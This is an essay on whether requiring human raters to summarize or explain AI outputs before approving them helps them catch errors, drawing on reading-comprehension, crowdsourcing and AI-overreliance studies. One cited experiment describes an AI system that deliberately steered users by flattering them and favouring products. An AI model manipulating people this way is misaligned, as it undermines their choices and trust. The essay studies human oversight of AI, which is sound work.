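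Self-explanation may work poorly for problem-solving tasks. Secondary students who explained the steps of a solution to themselves did not judge their understanding more accurately (Baars, Leopold and Paas, 2018). In other research, working out all or part of a solution has improved judgments. Prinz and colleagues suggest that explaining was too demanding, so the students produced weak explanations from which they could learn little about what they understood. If people checking AI-written code have the same difficulty, they might learn more about how well they understand it by trying to write one of its functions from scratch than by explaining each line.

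## Does knowing that you understood a text help you see that it is wrong?

Raters who can tell which outputs they have understood may still be poor at finding errors in them. In most experiments so far, students read texts that the researchers treated as true, and counted as accurate if they could predict their own test scores. But a rater has to find errors in an output that may be false, usually while it is still on the screen.

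The paragraph on blood sugar and appetite shows how judging whether you understood a text differs from judging whether it is true. Suppose the writer had mixed up the two brain centers, so that rising blood sugar prompted eating and falling blood sugar reduced it. A reader who understood this version would conclude that an insulin injection, which lowers blood sugar, would not make a full animal eat more. If the researchers had based their answer key on the same faulty paragraph, they would mark this answer correct. The reader would score well, and might accurately predict that score, while believing something false.

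A reader who knew the truth might even do worse on such a test. Wiley and colleagues point out that a question tests prior knowledge, not comprehension, if readers can't answer it by combining ideas from the text. Researchers measuring comprehension therefore try to avoid questions that depend heavily on outside knowledge. But raters often need that knowledge to recognize a false statement.

### How many more errors could a rater catch?

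A rater can understand a passage and still miss the error in it. In an invented example, a rater checks 100 outputs, 20 of which contain one error each. The rater understands the faulty passage in 12 of these 20 outputs (60 percent) and notices the error in 6 of those 12.

Now suppose the rater writes a summary of each output, realizes which ones they misunderstood, and rereads those. If this raises the share of faulty passages they understand to 80 percent, they will understand 16 and catch 8 errors. The table compares this with other possible improvements.

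| | Faulty passages understood | Share of errors noticed in them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12 of 20 | 50% | 6 |
| Rereading after summaries | 16 of 20 | 50% | 8 |
| Full understanding | 20 of 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Better checking only | 12 of 20 | 75% | 9 |
| Rereading and better checking | 16 of 20 | 75% | 12 |

Even with full understanding, the rater would miss half of the errors. Catching that half depends on what the rater knows and how carefully they check. With these numbers, better checking alone would help slightly more than summaries and rereading, but summaries and rereading could help more if the rater understood very little to begin with.

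Catching the two extra errors could also take a lot of rereading. Suppose the rater misunderstands 40 percent of the sound outputs too, and notices three-quarters of all their misunderstandings when they fail to summarize an output. They would reread 30 outputs, only 6 of which contain an error. If rereading helped them understand 4 of those 6, they would notice 2 of the errors.

The example assumes that raters notice half of the errors however they came to understand a passage. Passages that take two readings may also be harder to check, which would make the gain smaller. But the error may be what made the passage confusing, and a rater who tries to work out why may well find it.

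### Contradictions in plain view

Readers often miss errors even when they are looking for them. The best evidence comes from *The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982). In the first study, which used the 1,600-word text on visual perception, 92 percent of 24 students said they were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage with the contradiction. The researchers then repeated the study, interviewed the students afterward, and found that none had noticed the contradiction and decided to ignore it.

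In the main experiment, the researchers made the task much easier by removing the need to infer anything to see the contradiction. Each of 94 psychology students read three short texts, two of which ended with a sentence that contradicted the one just before it. The researchers told them to search for contradictions and showed them two in a practice text. Students could look at each text for as long as they liked. To get credit, they had to write down the numbers of the two contradictory sentences and explain the conflict.

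In one text, for example, students read that polls showed voters switching between parties and candidates. The next sentence explained "this stability" in their opinions. In another version, the last sentence ended with a new conclusion, "thus stabilizing political opinions." The table shows how many students found the contradictions.

| | Contradiction worded as something already established | Contradiction worded as new information |
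|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph text | 42 of 47 (89%) | 32 of 47 (68%) |
| Three-paragraph text | 30 of 47 (64%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |

Glenberg and colleagues had predicted both differences. A phrase such as "this stability" prompts readers to look for the stability in what they just read, and they find the opposite. Readers have no reason to look for an earlier mention of something new, so they may add it to what they know. A longer text also gives them more earlier ideas to connect it to, and some of those connections don't reveal the conflict. If the same is true of AI outputs, raters will find it especially hard to catch a wrong conclusion at the end of a long report.

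When texts had no contradictions, the students still reported them in 17 percent of one-paragraph texts and 30 percent of three-paragraph texts. Any method that makes raters more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject more good outputs as well as more bad ones.

Forgetting cannot easily explain the missed contradictions, because the students had the text in front of them. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, a 1979 study of elementary school children, Ellen Markman found that even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, even though the children could recall the relevant information when asked and could draw the necessary inferences.

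According to *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?*, readers may miss an inconsistency because they never store both statements in memory, or because they store both but never compare them. A summary from memory could reveal the first problem if the reader notices that something is missing. It is less likely to solve the second, because a reader can write down two incompatible statements without comparing them.

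### Would readers have known to look again?

A summary is supposed to help by making raters less confident about the outputs they need to reread. In the contradiction experiment, the students' unaided confidence would have been a poor guide to which texts to reread. They rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 4, and 45 of the 66 contradictions they missed were in texts they rated 3 or 4. If they had reread only the texts they rated 1 or 2, they would have had a second chance to find only the other 21.

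The ratings were only weakly related to whether students found the contradiction. Students found it in 68 percent of the faulty texts they rated 3 or 4, and in 54 percent of those they rated 1 or 2. Part of the reason may be that some students gave low ratings because they were lost, while others did so because they had found the contradiction and concluded that the text made no sense.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until they meet a difficulty, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption saves effort and is often reasonable. But a well-written AI output may contain few such difficulties even when its argument is wrong. Writing a delayed summary could alert readers that something is wrong, but only if the error makes the output hard to summarize.

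Thiede and Anderson found that delayed summaries improved readers' relative accuracy, meaning their ability to rank texts by how well they understood them. Even a large improvement in this ability would not help a rater decide where to set the threshold for approval. A rater could rank ten outputs perfectly and still be confident enough to approve all ten.

Raters need absolute accuracy to apply a cutoff well, and the evidence that summaries and keywords improve it is much weaker. A company could avoid the problem by sending a second reviewer the 20% of outputs that each rater understood least. But this would send the same number of outputs from a batch with two errors as from one with twenty. It would also miss errors in passages the rater understood, which are 12 of the 20 errors in the invented example.

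### Errors that readers know enough to catch

Readers also often miss errors that conflict with what they already know. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, describe an earlier experiment in which Linda Baker gave college students a passage about how governors win over legislators. It included a sentence about Ronald Reagan inviting legislators to his home when he was governor of Montana. Most of the students knew that Reagan had been governor of California, but only 24 percent noticed a problem when Baker asked them to underline anything hard to understand. When she warned them that some facts would conflict with what they knew, 51 percent noticed.

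The sentence about Reagan is easy to understand, so readers who judged their own understanding more accurately would not be much better at noticing the error. Writing a summary would not help much either, because most people would probably write that governors socialize with legislators and leave out Montana. The warning helped because it gave students a reason to compare the text with what they knew.

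Baker and Wagner tested whether people are more likely to miss a false claim when it seems incidental to the sentence. They had 32 undergraduates listen to 64 sentences and judge each one true or false. Thirty-six of the sentences contained a claim that students in a preliminary study had confidently recognized as false. One described the Emerald City as "named after the precious red stone."

The students caught an average of 16.0 out of 18 false facts in main clauses (89 percent) and 14.6 out of 18 in subordinate clauses (81 percent). In a second experiment, readers asked to find false information in paragraphs showed the same tendency.

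The students had better conditions than most raters can expect. They considered only one sentence at a time, about two-thirds of the sentences were false, and the facts were common knowledge. A rater who checks long, mostly correct outputs has less reason to suspect each subordinate clause.

Raters who notice that an output conflicts with what they believe also have to decide which is wrong. Richter and Singer (2017) point out that readers sometimes need to revise what they believe in response to a text, and often fail to. A rater with a common misconception might understand a correct output but reject it because it contradicts that misconception. Raters need a reliable source to check so they can settle such conflicts.

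### Broken arguments and wrong figures

Anderson and Thiede found that readers rely more on gist when they judge their understanding after a delayed summary. Writing one should therefore give raters a better chance of noticing that an argument doesn't hold together than that a figure is wrong.

Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, used a paragraph about the economy of a past civilization that shows the difference. They wrote two faulty versions, changing one word in each. In the first, the opening sentence describes a poor economy, but the rest of the paragraph describes control of trade routes, successful industries and flourishing agriculture. In the second, one sentence describes all industries as privately owned, and the next describes the textile industry as government-owned.

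A rater who tries to summarize the first version in one sentence has to decide whether the economy was rich or poor, and may notice that the paragraph supports both. The second version is easy to summarize accurately as a prosperous economy with strong trade and industry, and the rater can do so without thinking about who owned the textile industry.

Baker and Anderson had 90 college students read history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time. The students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with other parts of the passage, and looked back at them more often. The study did not test summaries, but it suggests that many readers react to inconsistencies as they read, which is encouraging for methods that help people use such reactions.

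However, warning half of the students about the inconsistencies did not make them read more slowly, look back more or notice more errors. Baker and Anderson thought all the students might already have been reading carefully because they expected questions. The warning in Baker's other experiment worked better, but the students there began with a vaguer instruction, to underline anything hard to understand. Raters already know that an output may be wrong, so a general reminder to look for errors may not help them much.

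A rater can summarize a report well without noticing that a figure is wrong. If the report gives a market's annual growth as 40 percent and the correct figure is 4 percent, "the market is growing" is an accurate summary of either version. To catch the error, the rater has to compare the figure with a source, or at least ask whether it is plausible. A successful summary could even do harm if it made the rater more confident in the whole report, including figures nobody had checked.

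### Good summaries of bad texts

The strongest reason to doubt that summaries will improve sign-off is that people can accurately summarize a fluent but false text. A rater could read the mixed-up paragraph on blood sugar, wait an hour, and describe the two brain centers without hesitation. They would be right to conclude that they had understood the paragraph. If they then treated that understanding as evidence that the paragraph was correct, writing the summary would make them more likely to approve it.

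Readers can also reinterpret an inconsistent text so that it seems consistent, without realizing it. Baker and Anderson describe a 1979 study in which Baker gave college students six passages, each with an inconsistent fact, an ambiguous reference or the wrong connecting word. After the students had read the passages and answered questions, Baker told them that the passages contained problems and let them reread. The students still identified only 38 percent of the problems.

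Many of the students had resolved the confusing parts themselves, either by making an inference or by giving the passage a meaning its author had not intended. Others noticed the confusion but thought it too trivial to resolve. Baker and Anderson argue that most of these students were keeping track of their understanding. That may be true, but a rater who mentally corrects an output and then approves it is still approving a faulty output.

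Otero and Kintsch (1992) reported similar repairs in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*. Participants read short paragraphs with contradictory statements and later recalled them. Those who had missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, recalled neither, or explained the contradiction away. Using a model of reading, they attributed this to readers trusting too much in their overall interpretation of a text or in what they already believed.

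A delayed summary may have the same problem, because it relies on the reader's overall interpretation. If the rater has forgotten one of two contradictory statements, the summary will be more coherent than the output and easier to write. Self-explanation may carry a similar risk, because a resourceful rater who asks how two steps fit together might supply the missing link without noticing that the output lacks it.

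Raters could reduce this risk by comparing their summary with the output. They would look for claims they had left out and connections they had added, and check whether the output supports those connections. This takes longer than writing the summary alone, but it uses the text that raters have available.

### When a failed summary leads back to the text

The best argument for summaries is that a rater can use them to decide when to reread. Palincsar and Brown (1984) argue in *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities* that failing to produce an adequate summary is a clear sign that a reader needs to reread or clarify something. If the rater still can't explain how the argument works after a second reading, the output itself may be at fault. One pupil in the study said "Boy, this paragraph sure is a mess" after reaching this conclusion about a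 passage.

Palincsar and Brown also provide some of the only direct evidence on whether learning to summarize helps people detect errors. They worked with seventh graders who could read aloud fluently but understood little of what they read. In reciprocal teaching, an adult and a pair of pupils took turns leading a discussion of each section of a text. The leader asked a question about the section, summarized it, and where appropriate clarified anything confusing or predicted what would come next. The adult helped a lot at first, then gradually less. The six pupils had about 20 half-hour sessions.

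Before the training, none of the six students answered more than 40 percent of comprehension questions about new passages correctly. Five of them eventually reached a steady 70 to 80 percent, about the same as average readers in their grade.

To test whether the pupils had also become better at finding errors, the researchers showed them stories on a computer, one line at a time, and asked whether each line made sense. They read four stories before the training and four after it. Each set had 36 lines, three of which did not fit the story's title. Six similar pupils took the same tests but stayed in their usual reading classes.

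After a correction for guessing, the trained pupils' average score for finding errors rose from 1.29 to 1.92 out of 3, while the other pupils' score fell from 1.58 to 1.35. Most of the trained pupils' improvement seems to come from wrongly rejecting fewer good lines. Each set had only three faulty lines, but the average number of lines these pupils judged correctly rose from 29 to 34.3. Working back from the two averages gives about 1.9 faulty lines caught before the training and 2.2 after it. The number of good lines wrongly rejected fell from about 6 to fewer than 1.

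Rejecting fewer good outputs would be valuable to a company, but it would not reduce the number of bad ones that raters approve. The paper's second study is slightly more encouraging on that point. Teachers used the method with 21 pupils in their existing reading groups, and *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Monitoring Activities* (Palincsar and Brown, 1983) describes the study more fully. The corrected score rose from 1.26 to 1.89, which means pupils caught about 1.8 faulty lines before the training and 2.2 after it. False alarms fell from about 4 to between 1 and 2. But the published results for this test have no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the change.

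It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from summarizing. The pupils learned four activities together, and one of them, clarifying, involves looking for things that don't make sense. They summarized each section soon after reading it, without the delay that improved judgment in other experiments. They also had much more room to improve in comprehension than most professional raters would.

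The faulty lines in these stories conflicted with the title, so paying attention to the gist should help readers find them. Learning to summarize may be less useful for finding wrong details. On a separate test of summarizing, some of the pupils' largest gains were in crossing out trivial and redundant material. A rater who learned the same skill might leave out the detail that was wrong.

A test closer to a rater's job would give adults long outputs, some with errors planted in both the arguments and the figures. Some adults would write delayed summaries and then return to the text, while others would spend the same time rereading. The researchers would count the errors each group caught and the good outputs it rejected, and record whether the raters had understood the faulty passages. The results would show whether summaries help raters find more errors and, if so, whether they do this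 by improving understanding or by encouraging people to check.

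## What happens when people must explain before they judge?

People have sometimes judged more accurately when they had to justify their judgments. In the largest study, online workers had to paste in evidence for their ratings, and this requirement may have helped mainly by discouraging carelessness. Methods that make people stop and think before they accept advice from an AI have had mixed results. None of the studies below had raters summarize an AI output from memory after a delay, so they are only indirect evidence on whether that would help.

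These studies, unlike most of the reading experiments, tested whether people judged the material itself correctly, so "accuracy" in this section means the share of judgments that were right.

### Quoting evidence for a rating

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues studied workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw a search query and a description of what the searcher wanted, then rated a web page's relevance on a four-point scale. In one version, they gave only a rating. In another, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. In a third, a new worker saw someone else's rating and excerpt, decided whether to change the rating, and explained why in writing.

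The researchers collected five ratings for each of 700 pages in each version and compared them with ratings from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search engines. The table shows how well workers sorted the pages into relevant and irrelevant. Kappa measures agreement between workers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Accuracy of a single worker | Agreement (kappa) | Accuracy of five workers combined |
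|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 0.61 | 86% |
| Rating with an excerpt | 80% | 0.79 | 92% |
| Reviewing another worker's rating and excerpt | 85% | 0.85 | 96% |

This is a large improvement. A worker who called every page relevant would have been right about 54 percent of the time, and workers who gave only a rating did not do much better. The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement in the second row came just from requiring excerpts.

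The requirement also slowed experienced workers very little. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They made up 8 percent of the workers but did about half of the work. They took longer to reach that speed when they had to find excerpts. In an earlier project by Zaidan and colleagues, annotators took twice as long when they had to mark the words that supported their labels.

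Why the excerpts helped is less clear. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, suggest that requiring them discourages cheating. A worker who earns a fixed amount per task can click on a rating without reading the page, but finding a plausible excerpt for a random rating takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. Some careless workers may also have avoided the version that required more work, since both versions paid five cents. If these are the main reasons, a company whose raters are already conscientious would gain much less from requiring excerpts.

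Looking for an excerpt may also have made workers check whether the page supported their first impression, which could help careful raters too. But this would still differ from how delayed summaries work, because the workers had the page in front of them and could quote a sentence without understanding it.

The researchers also used the excerpts to filter the ratings. When they kept only ratings whose excerpts closely matched another worker's excerpt for the same page, the accuracy of the combined ratings rose from 92 to 96 percent. They asked for excerpts instead of free text partly because a computer can compare excerpts automatically.

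Reviewers corrected 82 percent of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones. This is encouraging for companies that can afford a second rater, but it doesn't show that the excerpt or the written explanation helped. Testing whether they did would have required two more groups of reviewers, one that saw only the rating and one that didn't have to explain its decisions.

### Interpreting an output before seeing its source

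One early project had people write about AI outputs before rating them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries. Before comparing two summaries, the labelers wrote a "naive interpretation" of each without seeing the original post. The researchers found this helpful because it revealed ambiguities that labelers might have missed if they had read the post first.

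One published example shows how this could work. A vet's assistant wrote in a post that fleas were becoming resistant to the usual treatments and that only a drug called Comfortis had worked. A model's summary listed Comfortis among the products fleas were becoming resistant to. Someone who had seen only the summary would probably write that Comfortis was losing its effect, and would notice the conflict on reading the post. Someone who already knew what the post said might skim the summary and assume it matched.

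Unlike a delayed summary, this method has the labeler go on to compare an interpretation with a source, so it should help with errors in outputs that are easy to understand. It works only if there is a source, as there is for a summary or a translation but often not for an answer to a question.

Stiennon and colleagues did not report a comparison with labelers who skipped the interpretations, so the effect of the interpretations on accuracy is unknown. On one set of summaries, the labelers chose the same summary as the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The labelers did well by that standard, but the researchers had also trained them, answered their questions in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest ones.

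In a later project, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues had labelers compare two summaries before writing anything. The labelers then described the most important shortcoming of one summary and wrote an ideal summary of their own. Writing after a comparison can't improve that comparison, although practice in naming faults might improve later ones. The writing might even lead labelers to look for reasons to support a choice they have already made. Either project could have measured the effect of writing by letting a random half of the labelers skip it.

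### Defending an answer to someone who disagrees

People may find more of their mistakes when someone replies to their explanation. In MicroTalk, a system built by Drapeau and colleagues, online workers answered a question, justified their answer, read another worker's argument for a different answer, and then reconsidered. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared MicroTalk with a system that paired workers who disagreed and had them debate in a live chat. The workers had to decide whether a sentence supported a claim about where a person had lived.

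Individual accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points with MicroTalk and by 16.7 points with live debate. In a second task, based on the word-association game Codenames, debate raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. MicroTalk's workers wrote a justification, saw a counterargument and got a second chance to answer, so the 6.8-point gain can't be attributed to writing alone. The larger gain with debate suggests that much of the benefit comes from having another person respond to your reasoning, which doesn't happen when a rater writes an explanation alone.

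Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar among themselves. They agreed on 65 to 80 percent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 percent after discussing them. This is weaker evidence than the *Cicero* result, because two people can talk each other into the wrong answer, and the workers in *Cicero* became more accurate as well as more likely to agree.

### Stopping to think before accepting advice

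People often accept advice from AI systems even when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. One proposed remedy is cognitive forcing, which designs a task so that people must think before they can accept the advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. With AI advice, a common version makes people commit to their own answer before they see the system's.

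In a 2021 study, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing people explanations of the advice did. However, people tended to dislike the versions that worked best. This is a problem for a company that wants raters to do the task hundreds of times, because raters who dislike it will have a reason to get through it with as little thought as possible.

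The method does not always work. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on an activity that closely resembles sign-off. They had 214 people review an AI system's work on five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing meeting minutes. For each task, people saw the system's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

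People first rated how ready the work was to use. They then went through one of four procedures:

- The assumptions group had to identify what the system had assumed in at least one step of its plan, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- The what-if group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group did both.
- The control group just clicked a button to proceed.

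Afterward, everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the error or correctly reported that there was none.

The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty drafts, while the what-if group did worst on both measures. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the control group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the choice of question matters more strongly than it supports the claim that asking a question helps.

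A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (an odds ratio of 0.45). But it also reverses the order of all four groups, and it shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, where the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. One explanation is that the researchers accidentally swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback in the adjusted analysis. The assumptions question helped if they did, but may have done harm if they didn't.

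Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a question could help. While answering, they often went back to the source document, even if they had hardly looked at it before. One person did not know how to start checking a draft until answering the question led them to a step that relied on information missing from the source. Writing a summary from memory might not have sent people back to the source.

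People were poor judges of how well the questions worked. The group that answered both questions found them more helpful than the other groups found theirs, but its feedback was not reliably more accurate than the control group's. A company that asked its raters which method was most useful could easily choose the wrong one.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a warning works better when people also write a response. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI system that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favoring particular products. People who got no warnings followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations the researchers tracked, compared with 53.7 percent for people who got a warning whenever a second system detected steering.

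A third group got the same warnings but also had to write a response to them. They followed 63.0 percent of the recommendations, which did not differ reliably from either of the other groups' figures. With only about 30 people in each group, this does not show that writing made the warnings less effective, but it gives no sign that writing made them more effective. The researchers suspect that writing may compete for people's attention in a long conversation.

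Participants in the study could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged one, and the warnings did not reliably change that. If the researchers had counted only flags, they would have concluded that the warnings did nothing. For the same reason, a trial with raters should record both the outputs they approve and the errors they report.

### Considering both sides

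Another way to make people defer less to an AI system is to have them consider the case against its answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Each of the 192 participants got four difficult questions with two possible answers each. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

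Everyone first chose an answer and said how confident they were. Half of the participants then read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer. Next, everyone questioned the model in a chat and gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four questions.

People still deferred to the model after choosing an answer first. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53 percent before the chat to 81 percent after. People who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong.

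Even so, reading both arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall. Participants who read them gave the right final answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. Only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, so any extra doubt about its correct answers could easily cancel out the gain on the wrong ones. Reading both arguments might still be useful for a company that worries more about approving bad outputs than about rejecting good ones. However, the gain on wrong answers comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

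Reading both arguments made people less deferential, but it also made their stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. This was measured with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The mean score was 0.376 for people who read the arguments and 0.329 for those who didn't.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had people check a model's long answers by researching them online. People became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong.

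Nobody in these experiments had to write an argument against an answer. People might take an objection more seriously if they had to come up with it themselves, or they might come up with a weak one, dismiss it, and feel more certain than before.

### Reading the AI system's explanation instead

Raters could save time by reading an AI system's explanation of an output instead of writing their own, but a fluent explanation can convince people of a wrong answer as well as a right one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for evidence on each sentence, explained its reasoning and given a verdict.

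The researchers randomly assigned people to ten groups averaging about 72 each. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the others saw different parts of its output. The main results come from 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low and its accuracy was only about 60 percent.

People who worked alone were right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for those who saw the search results and the quotations that the fact-checker had selected. People who also saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence were not reliably more accurate than those who worked alone.

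The full explanations failed because people trusted them too much. When the fact-checker's verdict was correct, people who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people working alone. When it was wrong, they did reliably worse than people working alone. The quotations were safer, raising accuracy to 79.3 percent when the verdict was correct and leaving people about as accurate as those working alone when it was wrong (64.0 versus 61.5 percent).

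Another group saw two full explanations for opposite verdicts. These people were no more accurate than people working alone, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues also found that presenting both sides did not improve accuracy overall.

In a later round, after people had more practice, accuracy among those working alone had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all 1,918 sentences. On the difficult sentences, even the quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the full explanations with confidence scores made people less accurate. A writing requirement could also lose its value as raters improve, so a company would need to keep testing it after the first few weeks.

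People can be persuaded even on questions they can answer without help. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to commonsense questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was a bedroom. A language model wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. The argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share bedrooms.

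Arguments against correct answers lowered those answers' ratings by more than a point on average, while arguments for wrong answers raised theirs by almost half a point. Surprisingly, arguments for correct answers also lowered their ratings, by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and 0.44 on general knowledge. The researchers suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious.

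People who saw arguments on both sides were still worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than people who saw no arguments, although the arguments contained no new evidence. Without arguments, people rated correct answers about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.9 points higher on the general ones. With both arguments, these gaps were about 1.0 and 1.5 points. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two sets of participants may explain part of the drop.

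An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research, a choice much like deciding whether to sign off. Everyone could open the documents behind the verdict. People found them the most useful source, but used them less when the system also gave an explanation. They went back to the documents when an explanation seemed incomplete or wrong, so bad explanations that look complete may be the most dangerous.

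Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which AI explanations reduced overreliance, but only when checking the answer with the explanation took less effort than solving the problem without it. Pointing to the line of a contract that settles a question could meet this condition, but a page of plausible reasoning probably wouldn't.

Raters who explain an output themselves should face less of this kind of risk. A rater who can't explain a step has a reason to look at it again, but may not notice the gap if the AI system has already filled it with a convincing sentence. Ready-made keywords and concept maps did not help readers either. But none of the studies in this section compared people who wrote their own explanation of an output with people who read the AI system's, so the advantage of writing one's own is only a reasonable guess.

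### Asking patients to repeat what they heard

Doctors face a similar problem when patients sign consent forms without understanding them. One solution is teach-back, in which patients describe a treatment and its risks in their own words before they sign. If they leave something out or get it wrong, the doctor explains it again and asks them to try once more. Another is to have patients pass a short test. Trials of both methods have mainly measured whether patients understand or remember more.

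Teach-back, like the proposed requirement for raters, makes people show that they understand something before they can approve it. The main difference is that the doctor knows what a good answer should contain, and will immediately correct a patient who forgets to mention the risk of infection. A rater who leaves out the weakest step of an argument may never find out. To get the same benefit, a company would need someone who understands the output well enough to correct the rater, and that person could probably have rated it instead.

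The goal of teach-back is also easier to meet, because it only has to show that patients understood the advice, not that the advice was good.

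## How would the requirement work in practice, and what would defeat it?

A company could turn the delayed-summary experiments into a routine for raters:

1. Read five or six outputs without scoring any of them.
2. Close them all.
3. Summarize each one from memory, in the order of reading, with only its title or prompt on the screen. Give the main conclusion and the reasons for it.
4. Note which summaries were hard to write, and reopen those outputs.
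5. Compare every output with its summary, and check its most important facts against a source.
6. Score the outputs.

No experiment has tested the whole sequence, but most of it copies methods that worked for students. Reading a whole batch first creates the delay, so when raters return to an output, what they remember depends more on what they understood. They summarize the outputs in the order they read them, because starting with the last one would mean summarizing it immediately after reading it. Mixing topics within a batch should also help, since readers judge their understanding less accurately when texts resemble each other.

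Raters should have to note how hard each summary was to write, because many students ignored their summaries when they rated their understanding, and those students' ratings were much less accurate. Reopening the outputs they struggled to summarize lets raters act on that difficulty. The checking step applies to every output, even those that were easy to summarize, because people can accurately summarize a false text. This step does not come from these experiments.

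If raters summarize with the output open, they can rephrase the sentences in front of them and learn little about what they understood. That may be why Bugg and McDaniel's students did not judge their understanding more accurately after writing questions with the passage in view. If raters close each output but summarize it without a delay, the summaries may not help either, because summarizing right after reading did not make students' judgments more accurate. A company that can't work in batches might do better to have raters explain each output to themselves on a second reading, with the text open, although that method has worked less consistently.

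For one long report, a rater could treat each section as a separate text. They would read the whole report, do something else so that there is a delay even for the last section, and then write down from the headings alone what each section concludes and what supports that conclusion. A diagram with empty boxes for the steps of the argument might work better than prose, since delayed diagrams helped students judge whether they had followed a causal chain. The evidence for treating sections as separate texts is weak. In the one thesis that had readers judge their understanding of parts of a single text, the method tested did not help. A reader who remembers the report's overall conclusion can also guess what a section must have argued, which would make a section they misunderstood easier to summarize.

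### What would it cost?

Suppose a rater has 400 minutes and spends 10 minutes on each output. Without summaries, they can score 40 outputs. If each output also needs a 4-minute summary, they can score only 28. Scoring all 40 would take 560 minutes, not counting any rereading.

Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how else the company could use the time. In the earlier invented example, a rater checked 100 outputs, 20 of which contained an error, and caught 6 errors without help. Summarizing every output and rereading 30 of them raised the number caught to 8. If each summary takes 4 minutes and each rereading takes 5, catching the two extra errors takes 550 minutes.

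In the same 550 minutes, a second rater could spend 10 minutes on each of 55 outputs. If the first rater rejected only the 6 faulty outputs they caught, 94 approved outputs remain, 14 of them faulty. A random 55 of these would contain about 8 faulty ones, and a second rater who also catches 30 percent of errors would find two or three of them.

The company could instead spend the 550 minutes looking up facts, which gives each output five and a half minutes. If 5 of the 14 missed errors are wrong figures, and there is time to look up half the figures, this would also catch two or three errors.

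With these numbers, the three options come out about even, so small changes in the assumptions would change which is best. Summaries do better if raters miss most errors because they misunderstand difficult arguments, particularly if a second rater would misunderstand the same ones. Fact-checking does better if the outputs are easy to follow but full of figures. The evidence for second raters is more direct. In McDonnell and colleagues' study, workers corrected 82 percent of the mistakes when they reviewed someone else's rating and excerpt, but they were judging whether web pages were relevant, which is much easier than checking a long argument.

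### Quizzes before merging code

Some programmers already have to show that they understand a code change before it can be accepted. Teams usually propose changes to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague reviews and approves before anyone merges it into the main version. Several small tools now add a quiz to this process.

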